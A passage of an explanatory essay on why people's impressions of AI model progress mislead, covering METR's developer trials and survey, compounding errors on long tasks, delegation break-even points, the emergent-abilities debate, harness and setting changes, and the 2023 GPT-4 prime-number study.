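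The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that it didn't show AI to be useless elsewhere, because AI had unusually little to offer on large projects that the developers already knew well. They also expected better models to speed up this kind of work, perhaps soon. But the gap between what the developers felt and what happened is still a reason to doubt anyone's estimate of how much time a tool has saved them, even if the tool is much better.

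### When developers would not give up AI

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The design was much the same, but METR paid developers only $50 an hour.

| Group | Estimated change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
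|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considered its data unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Without those caveats, the results could be used to argue that AI coding tools were overrated.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed".

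This is another selection effect, but it makes AI look less helpful than it is, unlike the success stories people post after a launch, because the trial is missing the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose ten tasks would take equally long by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The true saving is 23% (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50%). If developers leave those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

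Developers also finished fewer of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some developers' work was better or worse with AI than without it, which a comparison of times doesn't capture. The lower pay probably discouraged people as well. METR concluded that its figures were likely a lower bound on the speed-up, and only very weak evidence of how much it had grown since early 2025.

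In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and about 25% for the developer who seemed to gain the most. To estimate how much larger the true figure could be, TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gave a speed-up of roughly 20%.

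TFD deliberately leaned towards large effects and did not offer the 20% as a best guess. The true effect could still be larger, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, but a trial can't measure that saving if developers don't submit the task.

So the developers' impressions were probably closer to the truth in the second trial than in the first, at least about whether AI helped. METR relied partly on conversations with participants when it judged that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The developers' refusal to work without AI is also evidence, since they gave up paid work on tasks of their own choosing. But people can also refuse to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the research but was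 torn about joining the second, explaining, "I really like using AI!"

### What 349 people said about their own work

Surveys don't require persuading people to give up AI, but they again rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly academics, software engineers, researchers and founders or managers, and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

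A speedup can overstate the gain in value because people use AI for things they would otherwise never have done. METR gives the example of someone who spends 10% of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of their work, they can truthfully say that the week's output would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). But if the website hardly matters, the value of their work has barely changed. Many posts about a new model describe such projects, and a reader who takes "this would have taken me a month" as a month saved assumes that the author would have done the project without AI.

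The wording of the question also affected the answers. One question asked how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value people would have produced without it. METR had designed the questions to match, so that someone who answered "twice as long" to the first should answer roughly "half" to the second, but the answers differed meaningfully.

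The median respondent in METR's survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later, so they could easily have revised it downwards to fit their sense of progress. There is no clear sign that they did, because METR considers 1.3 broadly consistent with what developers in its first trial felt at the time. But those developers were actually working more slowly with AI, so people can remember their old opinion accurately and still misjudge the improvement if that opinion was wrong.

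The most enthusiastic answers did not stand up well to checking. Seven people had answered at least two of the three value questions with a factor of 10 or more, and METR looked at each case:

- In two cases it could see work that the person had published, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.
- In two others it was suspicious, because the claims didn't fit its sense of what AI agents could do.
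- One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output.
- For the remaining two it had too little information.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they were more realistic because they knew about the first trial. But they may have overcorrected, or they may do work in which AI helps less.

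The sample isn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply. METR still thinks average gains as high as respondents reported are plausible. It would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who forecast 2.5 for March 2027 report a similar figure then.

### Writing it down at the time

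Self-reports are most reliable when people describe what they did. METR learned what was wrong with its second trial largely because developers told it which tasks they were holding back. Surveys are cheap and can reach people in many kinds of work. But people are much less reliable when they have to estimate, in numbers, how their work would have gone without the tool.

METR's 19% slowdown came from self-reports. Developers noted how long they had spent on each task, and the researchers compared the times with and without AI. When the same developers estimated the overall effect from memory, they reported a 20% speed-up. To make that estimate, they had to remember dozens of hours of work and imagine doing it without AI, rather than just note how long they had worked on a single task. METR now lists time-use studies, in which people record how they spend their hours, among the ways to make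 future surveys more useful.

This kind of diary can be simple. Before starting a task, the user writes down the task, the model and harness, and how long they expect it to take. Afterwards they add the time they spent, the number of attempts and whether the result passed a check. They record failures as promptly as successes, before they forget them. They also save the prompt and the output, as van Gilst did with earlier models' attempts at the sheepdog game, so that they can later compare old and new work side by side.

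Even fresh notes contain errors. When Becker and colleagues analysed screen recordings in detail, they left out tasks where the recording and the developer's own figure differed by more than 20%. People who use several agents at once should log their own time, spent giving instructions and checking results, separately from the agents' running time. Otherwise an agent that works unattended for three hours will look like three hours of the user's work.

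A diary alone also can't show that a new model caused an improvement, because the tasks may have become easier or the user more skilled. To test this, the user can adapt METR's method and flip a coin before each task to choose between the old model and the new one, for as long as the developer still offers both. This should be easier to accept than METR's coin flip, which participants hated losing because they then had to work without AI, whereas here the user still gets a model they were recently happy with.

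## How gradual improvement can look sudden

Even a user who keeps a careful diary and flips a coin to decide which model to use can find a jump when progress was steady. The outcomes users care about, such as whether a whole task succeeds or whether the model saves them time, can change much faster than the abilities behind them.

### Long tasks multiply small errors

Suppose an AI agent needs 50 steps to fix a bug, counting each search, edit and test, and any failed step ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent fixes the bug with probability p^50. The table shows the probability of success for tasks of different lengths.

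| Reliability at each step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 86% | 22% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 98% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.999 | over 99% | 95% | 61% |

When a model's reliability on each step rises from 0.97 to 0.99, someone with 50-step tasks sees it go from usually failing to usually succeeding. Someone with five-step tasks may barely notice, and someone with 500-step tasks finds that it still almost always fails. All three could describe their experience accurately and still disagree about which release was the breakthrough.

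*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is about 23 steps at a per-step reliability of 0.97, 69 at 0.99 and 138 at 0.995. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so gains that look tiny on a test of short tasks can matter a great deal on long ones. Calling the gains tiny is also debatable, since a model with a reliability of 0.995 makes one sixth as many mistakes as one with 0.97.

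The formula assumes that step reliability stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiment contradicts the first two. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped, except in models that reason before answering.

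Positive correlation between errors at different steps doesn't always make a model worse at long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that errors are correlated in this way, and argues that this makes failure on long tasks exponentially worse. As a counterexample, suppose half of a model's tasks are easy and it makes no errors on them, while the other half are hard and it gets each step right 94% of the time. Its average reliability is 97% per step. If each task has 50 steps, it will complete all the easy tasks and about 5% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. With 97% reliability per step on every task, it would complete 22%.

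Recovery from errors can matter even more. With a step reliability of 0.97, an agent that repairs half its mistakes succeeds on the 50-step task 47% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten succeeds 86% of the time. So a developer could greatly improve performance on long tasks without making the model better at single steps. But an agent that already repairs nine mistakes in ten would gain much less from better steps. Going from 0.97 to 0.99 would raise its success rate only from 86% to 95%.

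An uncorrected mistake may also take a while to cause a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has a 3% chance of going off track at each step and, while off track, a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. The agent gets through 100 steps about 10% of the time if it can't recover, and about 60% of the time if it has a 25% chance per step of getting back on track.

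It is less clear how often real agents recover. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had agents resume long computer tasks from points where their own earlier attempts had gone wrong, without any hint about the mistake. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered less than a quarter of the time. But the test included only mistakes that had ruined the first attempt, not those the agents had repaired along the way. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined failed runs and found that later models were much better than GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

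Results from real tasks haven't settled how well the simple formula holds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data well, which means that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord abandoned that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis suggested that the failure rate falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data can't support this conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if the failure rate on each task were constant or rising.

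Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Reliability measured on short tasks may therefore overstate reliability on long ones.

### When delegating starts to pay

A user also has to decide whether giving a task to the model is worth the trouble. Suppose prompting the model and checking its work takes C minutes, doing the task by hand takes H minutes, and the user does it by hand whenever the model fails. If the success rate is p, delegating takes this long on average:

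C + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H only if p is greater than C / H.

One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* describes a one-hour task whose result takes 30 minutes to check, and advises delegating it only if the AI is very likely to succeed. By the formula, a success rate just over 50% is enough to save time on average. The agent in the 50-step example passes that point as its success rate rises from 22% to 61%. At 22%, delegating takes 77 minutes on average, 17 more than doing the task oneself. At 61% it takes 54 minutes, and at 78% it takes 43.

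The average time saved rises smoothly, by six minutes for every ten percentage points, but the user's behaviour changes abruptly, because someone who wants to save time should delegate none of these tasks at 49% and all of them at 51%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, a small change in the ability of the AI or the worker can abruptly switch the worker's best choice between manual work, delegation with checking and delegation without checking. Real people hesitate more than the workers in the model. But a user who has stopped checking will also find fewer failures, and may report that the AI has become reliable.

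OpenAI has estimated how often a model must succeed at real office work before delegating to it saves time. Its GDPval test uses realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the models' work with that of human professionals without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average and that reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, so delegating breaks even at a success rate of about 27%. A model succeeds when an expert prefers its work to the professional's. In the table, a speed below 1 means that using the model is slower than working without it.

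| Model | Success rate | Speed with one attempt, then by hand | Speed with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

OpenAI's best models improved roughly linearly on this test, but someone who moved from GPT-4o to o4-mini would have gone from losing time to saving a little. Repeated attempts increase both the losses below the break-even point and the gains above it, but don't move the point itself. With GPT-4o, a user who kept trying until the model succeeded would have taken more than twice as long as someone working by hand.

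These speeds were calculated rather than measured by timing people who worked this way. The calculation assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and it leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. It also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless. If the user in the one-hour example could repair a failed attempt in 45 minutes, the break-even point would fall from 50% to 33%.

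When a user crosses the break-even point, a tool that wasted their time starts to save it, so "It just works now" may be a fair description of their week. But the crossing shows only that the success rate has passed a level that depends partly on how long the user takes to check the output, and it would eventually do that whether progress was speeding up, steady or slowing down. Checking time also varies widely. Someone can check a small game by playing it for five minutes, while a lawyer may have to read every case the model cites. Each release can therefore take a different group of users past their break-even point, and some of them will truthfully report a jump.

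### Months of progress in one attempt

People who find that a model can't do a task often stop asking it to. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users tend to form an early impression of an AI and apply it to other kinds of work, so a failure at one task may also keep them from trying others. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports a complaint by Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at Tesla, that many people judge AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT.

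Suppose the success rate on a type of task rises by five percentage points a month, from 20% in January to 65% in October, with a new release every month. A user who tries ten tasks in January will see about two successes. If they next try ten in October, they will see about six or seven, and will probably credit the October release with the whole improvement, although it contributed only 5 of the 45 points. Someone who tried ten tasks every month would see, on average, half a success more each time, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

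Trying a single task once a month doesn't show well when the improvement happened either. With the same success rates, the chance of seeing the first success is 20% in January, 20% in February, 18% in March, 15% in April and 11% in May. Several people could start testing the same models on the same day and each report that the task began to work in a different month.

Many people go back to AI at the same time, after a big launch or when they have time off, so their reports come in clusters rather than spread over the year. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, says that the Christmas break gave people who had been too busy a chance to try the coding models of late 2025. Some of the excitement that followed may have been about improvements from earlier in the year. Such reports are much easier to judge if people say when they last tried the task,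 and with which model.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have also argued about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which appear only once a model's size, or the computing used to train it, passes some threshold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. Models did no better than chance at such tasks until they reached a certain scale, and then did much better.

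In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a test accepts a ten-digit answer only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 70% of the time will score about 3%, assuming independent errors. At 90% per digit it will score about 35%, and at 97% about 74%. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results using measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

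Later research found that scoring doesn't fully explain sudden improvements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared partly trained models' test results with their *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Performance on two large multiple-choice tests began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This was still true when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, which can rise gradually.

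*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, objects that several of the tasks Schaeffer and colleagues examined, including modular arithmetic, still show abrupt changes under the gentler measures. It also finds their definition of a jump too strict, because they required the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median difference between successive models. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

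Luck in training can matter as well. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that when models starting from different random seeds were trained to add numbers, their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. A developer who trains one model of each size could therefore see a jump because the larger one happened to land in the better cluster.

All-or-nothing scoring remains a good explanation for many sudden improvements, but a tester should check a finer measure before assuming it. The finer measure isn't always more relevant, though. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so its user has good reason to care about the all-or-nothing result.

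### Waves or a rising tide

The largest test of whether AI improves suddenly at ordinary work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. The preliminary results, published in March 2026, covered over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations by workers. The July version covers 6,648 tasks and over 60,000 evaluations. The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs.

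Mertens and colleagues tested whether AI improves in a "crashing wave", where models quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, or in a "rising tide", where they improve gradually at many tasks at once. They wrote realistic examples of each task in the study and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or more, which meant that a manager would accept them without edits.

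The success rate depended surprisingly little on how long a task would take a person. Making a task ten times as long lowers a success rate of 60% to about 53%. If every hour of work had to go right, independently of the others, a model that succeeded at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at only 0.6% of ten-hour tasks. The decline is steeper in METR's data, which come mostly from software tasks. There, the same increase in length would lower a success rate of 60% to about 34%.

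Newer models improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The same improvement looks far more dramatic when measured by task length, because the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to describe the improvement by success rate. When the success rate hardly depends on task length, even a slight improvement corresponds to a huge increase in length.

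The study is good evidence against sudden jumps in ability at short written work, but it provides little evidence about agents. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the researchers asked for no more than 700 words, so a "ten-hour task" didn't involve ten hours of opening files and correcting mistakes. The newest models it tested are from 2025.

A smooth average can also hide jumps on individual tasks. If 8% of tasks went from certain failure to certain success in a year and nothing else changed, the average would rise by eight percentage points, which is close to what the study found. The study tested each example on only five models, so it can't show how success on a single task changed from release to release.

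Individual workers could also have experienced a jump while models improved gradually. Someone who does 90-minute tasks, and needs an hour to brief the model and check its answer, saves time only if the model succeeds more than 67% of the time. The best models passed that rate between 2024 and 2025, so using them went from wasting this person's time to saving it.

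## What else changes when a new model is released

People who switch to a new model usually change other things at the same time, often without knowing it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it also changed the *system prompt* of its coding agent, Claude Code, which is the set of standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's own. Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one later test showed that this instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company removed it after four days.

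Anthropic had also changed the default *reasoning effort*, the setting for how long a model thinks. It lowered the default from high to medium on 4 March and reversed that on 7 April. By 23 April the default was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and high for other models. So someone who used Opus 4.6 in March and Opus 4.7 in late April, without changing the setting, got a new model and an effort level two steps higher.

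Each of these changes can make a new model look better or worse than it is:

| What changes | Why the new model may look better | Why it may look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The developer tuned it for the new model | It still suits the old model's habits |
| Tools | The model can now run its own tests | The model calls an old tool in the wrong format |
| Reasoning effort | The default is higher | The developer lowered it to save time |
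| Spending limit | The model can work for longer | The new model costs more, so the same money runs out sooner |
| System prompt | It warns against a common mistake | It cuts useful explanations |
| The user's skill | The user now gives clearer instructions | Old prompts no longer work well |
| The tasks | The user tries things they never gave the old model | The user's tasks are harder, so more of them fail |

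The change in the last row can even hide an improvement on every kind of task. Suppose the old model succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the new model at 90% and 50%. Someone who gave the old model only easy tasks and gives the new model an equal mix of easy and hard ones will see their success rate fall from 80% to 70%.

### The two-by-two test

To separate the model from the harness, a tester can run both models in both harnesses on the same tasks. Suppose these are the success rates:

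| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

A user who changed the model and the harness at once would see a jump of 40 percentage points, from 30% to 70%. The new model adds 20 points in the old harness (50 − 30) and 25 in the new one (70 − 45), so it accounts for 20 to 25 of the 40. The new harness adds 15 points with the old model and 20 with the new one.

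The separate gains of 20 and 15 add up to only 35. The other five points are an *interaction*, a gain that appears only when the new model and new harness work together:

70 − 45 − 50 + 30 = 5

A tester could split the interaction equally and credit the model with 22.5 points, but the split would be arbitrary.

The test needs many attempts. With 100 independent attempts in each of the four combinations, the margin of error is about 13 points on the model's gain in the old harness and about 19 on the interaction. Distinguishing a five-point interaction from zero would take roughly 1,400 attempts per combination. Most users only need to know whether the model contributed much, which takes far fewer.

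A comparison of models and harnesses has to keep everything else the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026) kept the tasks, model files, serving software, time limit and context length the same whenever it swapped harnesses. A tester can also measure the effect of reasoning effort by adding it as a third factor, which makes eight combinations. The old model should be rerun too, because last month's results may come from a different setup.

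Sometimes the main result is an interaction between model and harness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran several models in four harnesses and found that the ranking of the harnesses depended on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither harness was consistently better. If a new harness adds nothing to the old model's score and 30 points to the new model's, it makes little sense to attribute the gain to either the harness or the new model alone.

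### How much the harness matters

The largest comparison suggests that the model usually matters more than the harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models in two harnesses each on 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst model was 45 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst harness was nearly nine. But their models ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and successive releases are much closer together. The harness gap could be as large as the real improvement from one release to the next.

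*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports how scores on tests of fixing software bugs vary with the model and with the harness. In one simple harness, the score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Opus 4.5. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8%, depending on the harness. The harness can also make a large difference for more recent models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

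In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), however, METR found that Claude Code had no advantage over ReAct with the same model. ReAct is a basic loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, which is nearly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex did no better than METR's own harness. METR suspected that Claude Code needed a larger budget and quadrupled it, but the time horizon barely changed.

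METR's tasks run without human help, while Claude Code and Codex are mostly built for people who check on the agent as it works. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply. So Claude Code may help a lot or not at all, depending on the kind of work and the alternative it is compared with.

A newer harness isn't always better either. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code with the same model and the same 50 bugs. They found no statistically significant improvement in bugs fixed, though later releases used nearly twice as much computing. With only 50 bugs, they could have missed a modest gain. They point out that users who notice a decline after a harness update tend to blame the model.

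### The "coding overhang"

Users can also get better results because they have learned to use existing tools more effectively. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents were "not there" and that he mostly preferred autocomplete. By late December, he felt he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the past year's tools, and he thought failing to do so was a "skill issue".

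*Are We In A Coding Overhang?* argues that models can already do much more than programmers use them for. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described an example from his own work. He began investigating a memory leak by hand, while a colleague asked Claude, which fixed it on the first try. He thought new colleagues sometimes used the model best because they had no outdated assumptions about what it couldn't do.

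If this is right, a user can experience a jump without a new release. If they happen to learn a better way of working in the week after a launch, they will probably credit the model. A user who keeps giving each new model the same small jobs may report no improvement.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The rise was smooth, although Anthropic would have expected sharp jumps at each release if better models were the only cause. Anthropic suggests that people were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product itself was improving. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions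 of experience did so in over 40%.

This is only weak evidence of an overhang. Users don't all try harder tasks on the day of a release, so better models could also produce a smooth rise. Longer working time also doesn't show that the model succeeded. And some failures don't depend on the user's skill. One programmer replied to the overhang argument with an example in which Opus 4.5 couldn't work out how to restore a dropped connection properly, and left out the crucial step even when given the right plan.

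I expect there is some overhang, given how quickly the tools change, but nobody measured Karpathy's factor of ten. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

### When users say a model got worse

A claim that a model has declined needs the same evidence as a claim that it has improved. In August 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and they were right. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models:

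- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
- A fault in a compiler, which translates programs for the hardware, sometimes made the model overlook the most likely next word.

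Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide a serious bug that affects only some requests. Suppose a bug cuts the success rate from 80% to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate falls by 0.16 points, and even at 16% it falls by only 3.2 points. But the first bug was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Those users could have had much worse results for hours while a benchmark score barely changed.

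Users were right again in spring 2026, but this time the faults were in the harness. Besides the lower reasoning effort and the limit on words, Anthropic found a bug in Claude Code. The program was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept deleting it on every turn, so Claude lost the record of why it was doing things. Programs that used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Someone who checked the complaints that way would have found nothing wrong and might have wrongly dismissed them.

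A company is much more likely to publish a detailed explanation when it finds a fault, so these two cases don't show that most such complaints are justified. When many people thought GPT-4 was getting worse in 2023, Willison thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the model's flaws (*Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*).

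### Did GPT-4 forget prime numbers?

The study in Willison's title is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, the researchers asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

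Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers (those with smaller factors), the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A model that calls every number prime gets full marks on a test with only primes. If it switches to calling every number composite, its score falls to zero, even though it could never identify primes.

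Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. Their revised paper still shows a decline:

| GPT-4 version | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March version of GPT-4 scored much better on the revised test than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because of the numbers used. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all the rest prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that the model listed the possible factors and then mostly skipped the divisions, though it doesn't prove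 that GPT-4 relied on the last digit.

The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it, with replies averaging 638 characters, while the June version's replies averaged four characters, about the length of "[No]". Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the decline came from the June version not following it.

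Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its *behaviour*, what it does with a particular one. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed and found no evidence that it had lost capability. I think they are right, but the change was still a problem for anyone whose prompt had stopped working. The claim that GPT-4 got worse was also too broad, since its score on questions that required combining several facts rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

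### When a new model makes no difference

In early 2025, a founder of a start-up that uses AI to find security flaws in software reported that new models kept scoring higher on benchmarks without improving the company's product. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had helped immediately. The next two versions of Sonnet brought only small gains, and no other new model made a significant difference on the company's internal tests or in finding new bugs. Founders in other industries had told similar stories.

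The founder had good evidence for the narrower claim that putting a new model into the existing product didn't help much. The company had built that product around earlier models, and several readers suggested that OpenAI's new reasoning models needed different prompts or a different harness. The founder also said the scanner had improved a lot through ordinary engineering, so changes to the harness were clearly still improving the product. To find out what the new models could do, someone would have had to rebuild the harness for them and test the old models in it too.

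A poor harness may not be the whole explanation, though. The founder complained that models kept reporting "potential" problems after being told to report only flaws an attacker could exploit. A benchmark of self-contained puzzles wouldn't penalise this, so a model could easily score higher without improving the product.

The founder had hesitated to publish, fearing it would make the team look bad, so reports of no improvement may also go unpublished. Asked again after Opus 4.5 was released in late 2025, the founder said things were now completely different and was amazed by the flaws the latest models were finding. The original report may well have been accurate, but it did not predict how models would perform the following year.

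### Changes that nobody announces

People who never switch models may still find that theirs has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests to a particular model. The checks recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, which shift if the model or its setup changes. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints (15%). All but three involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. When asked, two of the companies declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. A suspected change may be far too small for a user to notice, and it may be an improvement.

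A precise name doesn't fully solve this. As *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, a company can change how it runs a model without changing its dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Harnesses change even faster. The five that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and updates can install automatically.

A useful record of an attempt therefore includes:

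- the date and the model's exact version name
- the harness and its version number
- the reasoning effort, spending limit and other settings, including any left at their defaults
- the tools and, where the user can see it, the system prompt
- the service that ran the model

The same model can work properly on one service and badly on another. The misrouting bug of August 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, but at most 0.18% of those sent through Amazon's Bedrock service.

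Users can't record a change they can't see, but they can detect one by rerunning the old model on the day a new one is released. If the old model succeeded at 30% of a large set of tasks last month and succeeds at 45% of them today, something other than the new model has improved.

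## How to build a fixed set of tasks

A user can rerun an old model on the same tasks only if they have kept the tasks. A task suite can have just one item, and by far the best-known example is Willison's prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is an image file made of written drawing instructions, so a model that only writes text can attempt one. The first drawings are from October 2024, and by November 2026 Willison had tagged 159 posts with the prompt's name.

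Willison's prompt has some features of a good test. The wording stays the same, the results are dated, and he publishes bad drawings along with good ones. He meant it as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models, but the drawings mostly improved as models became more useful.

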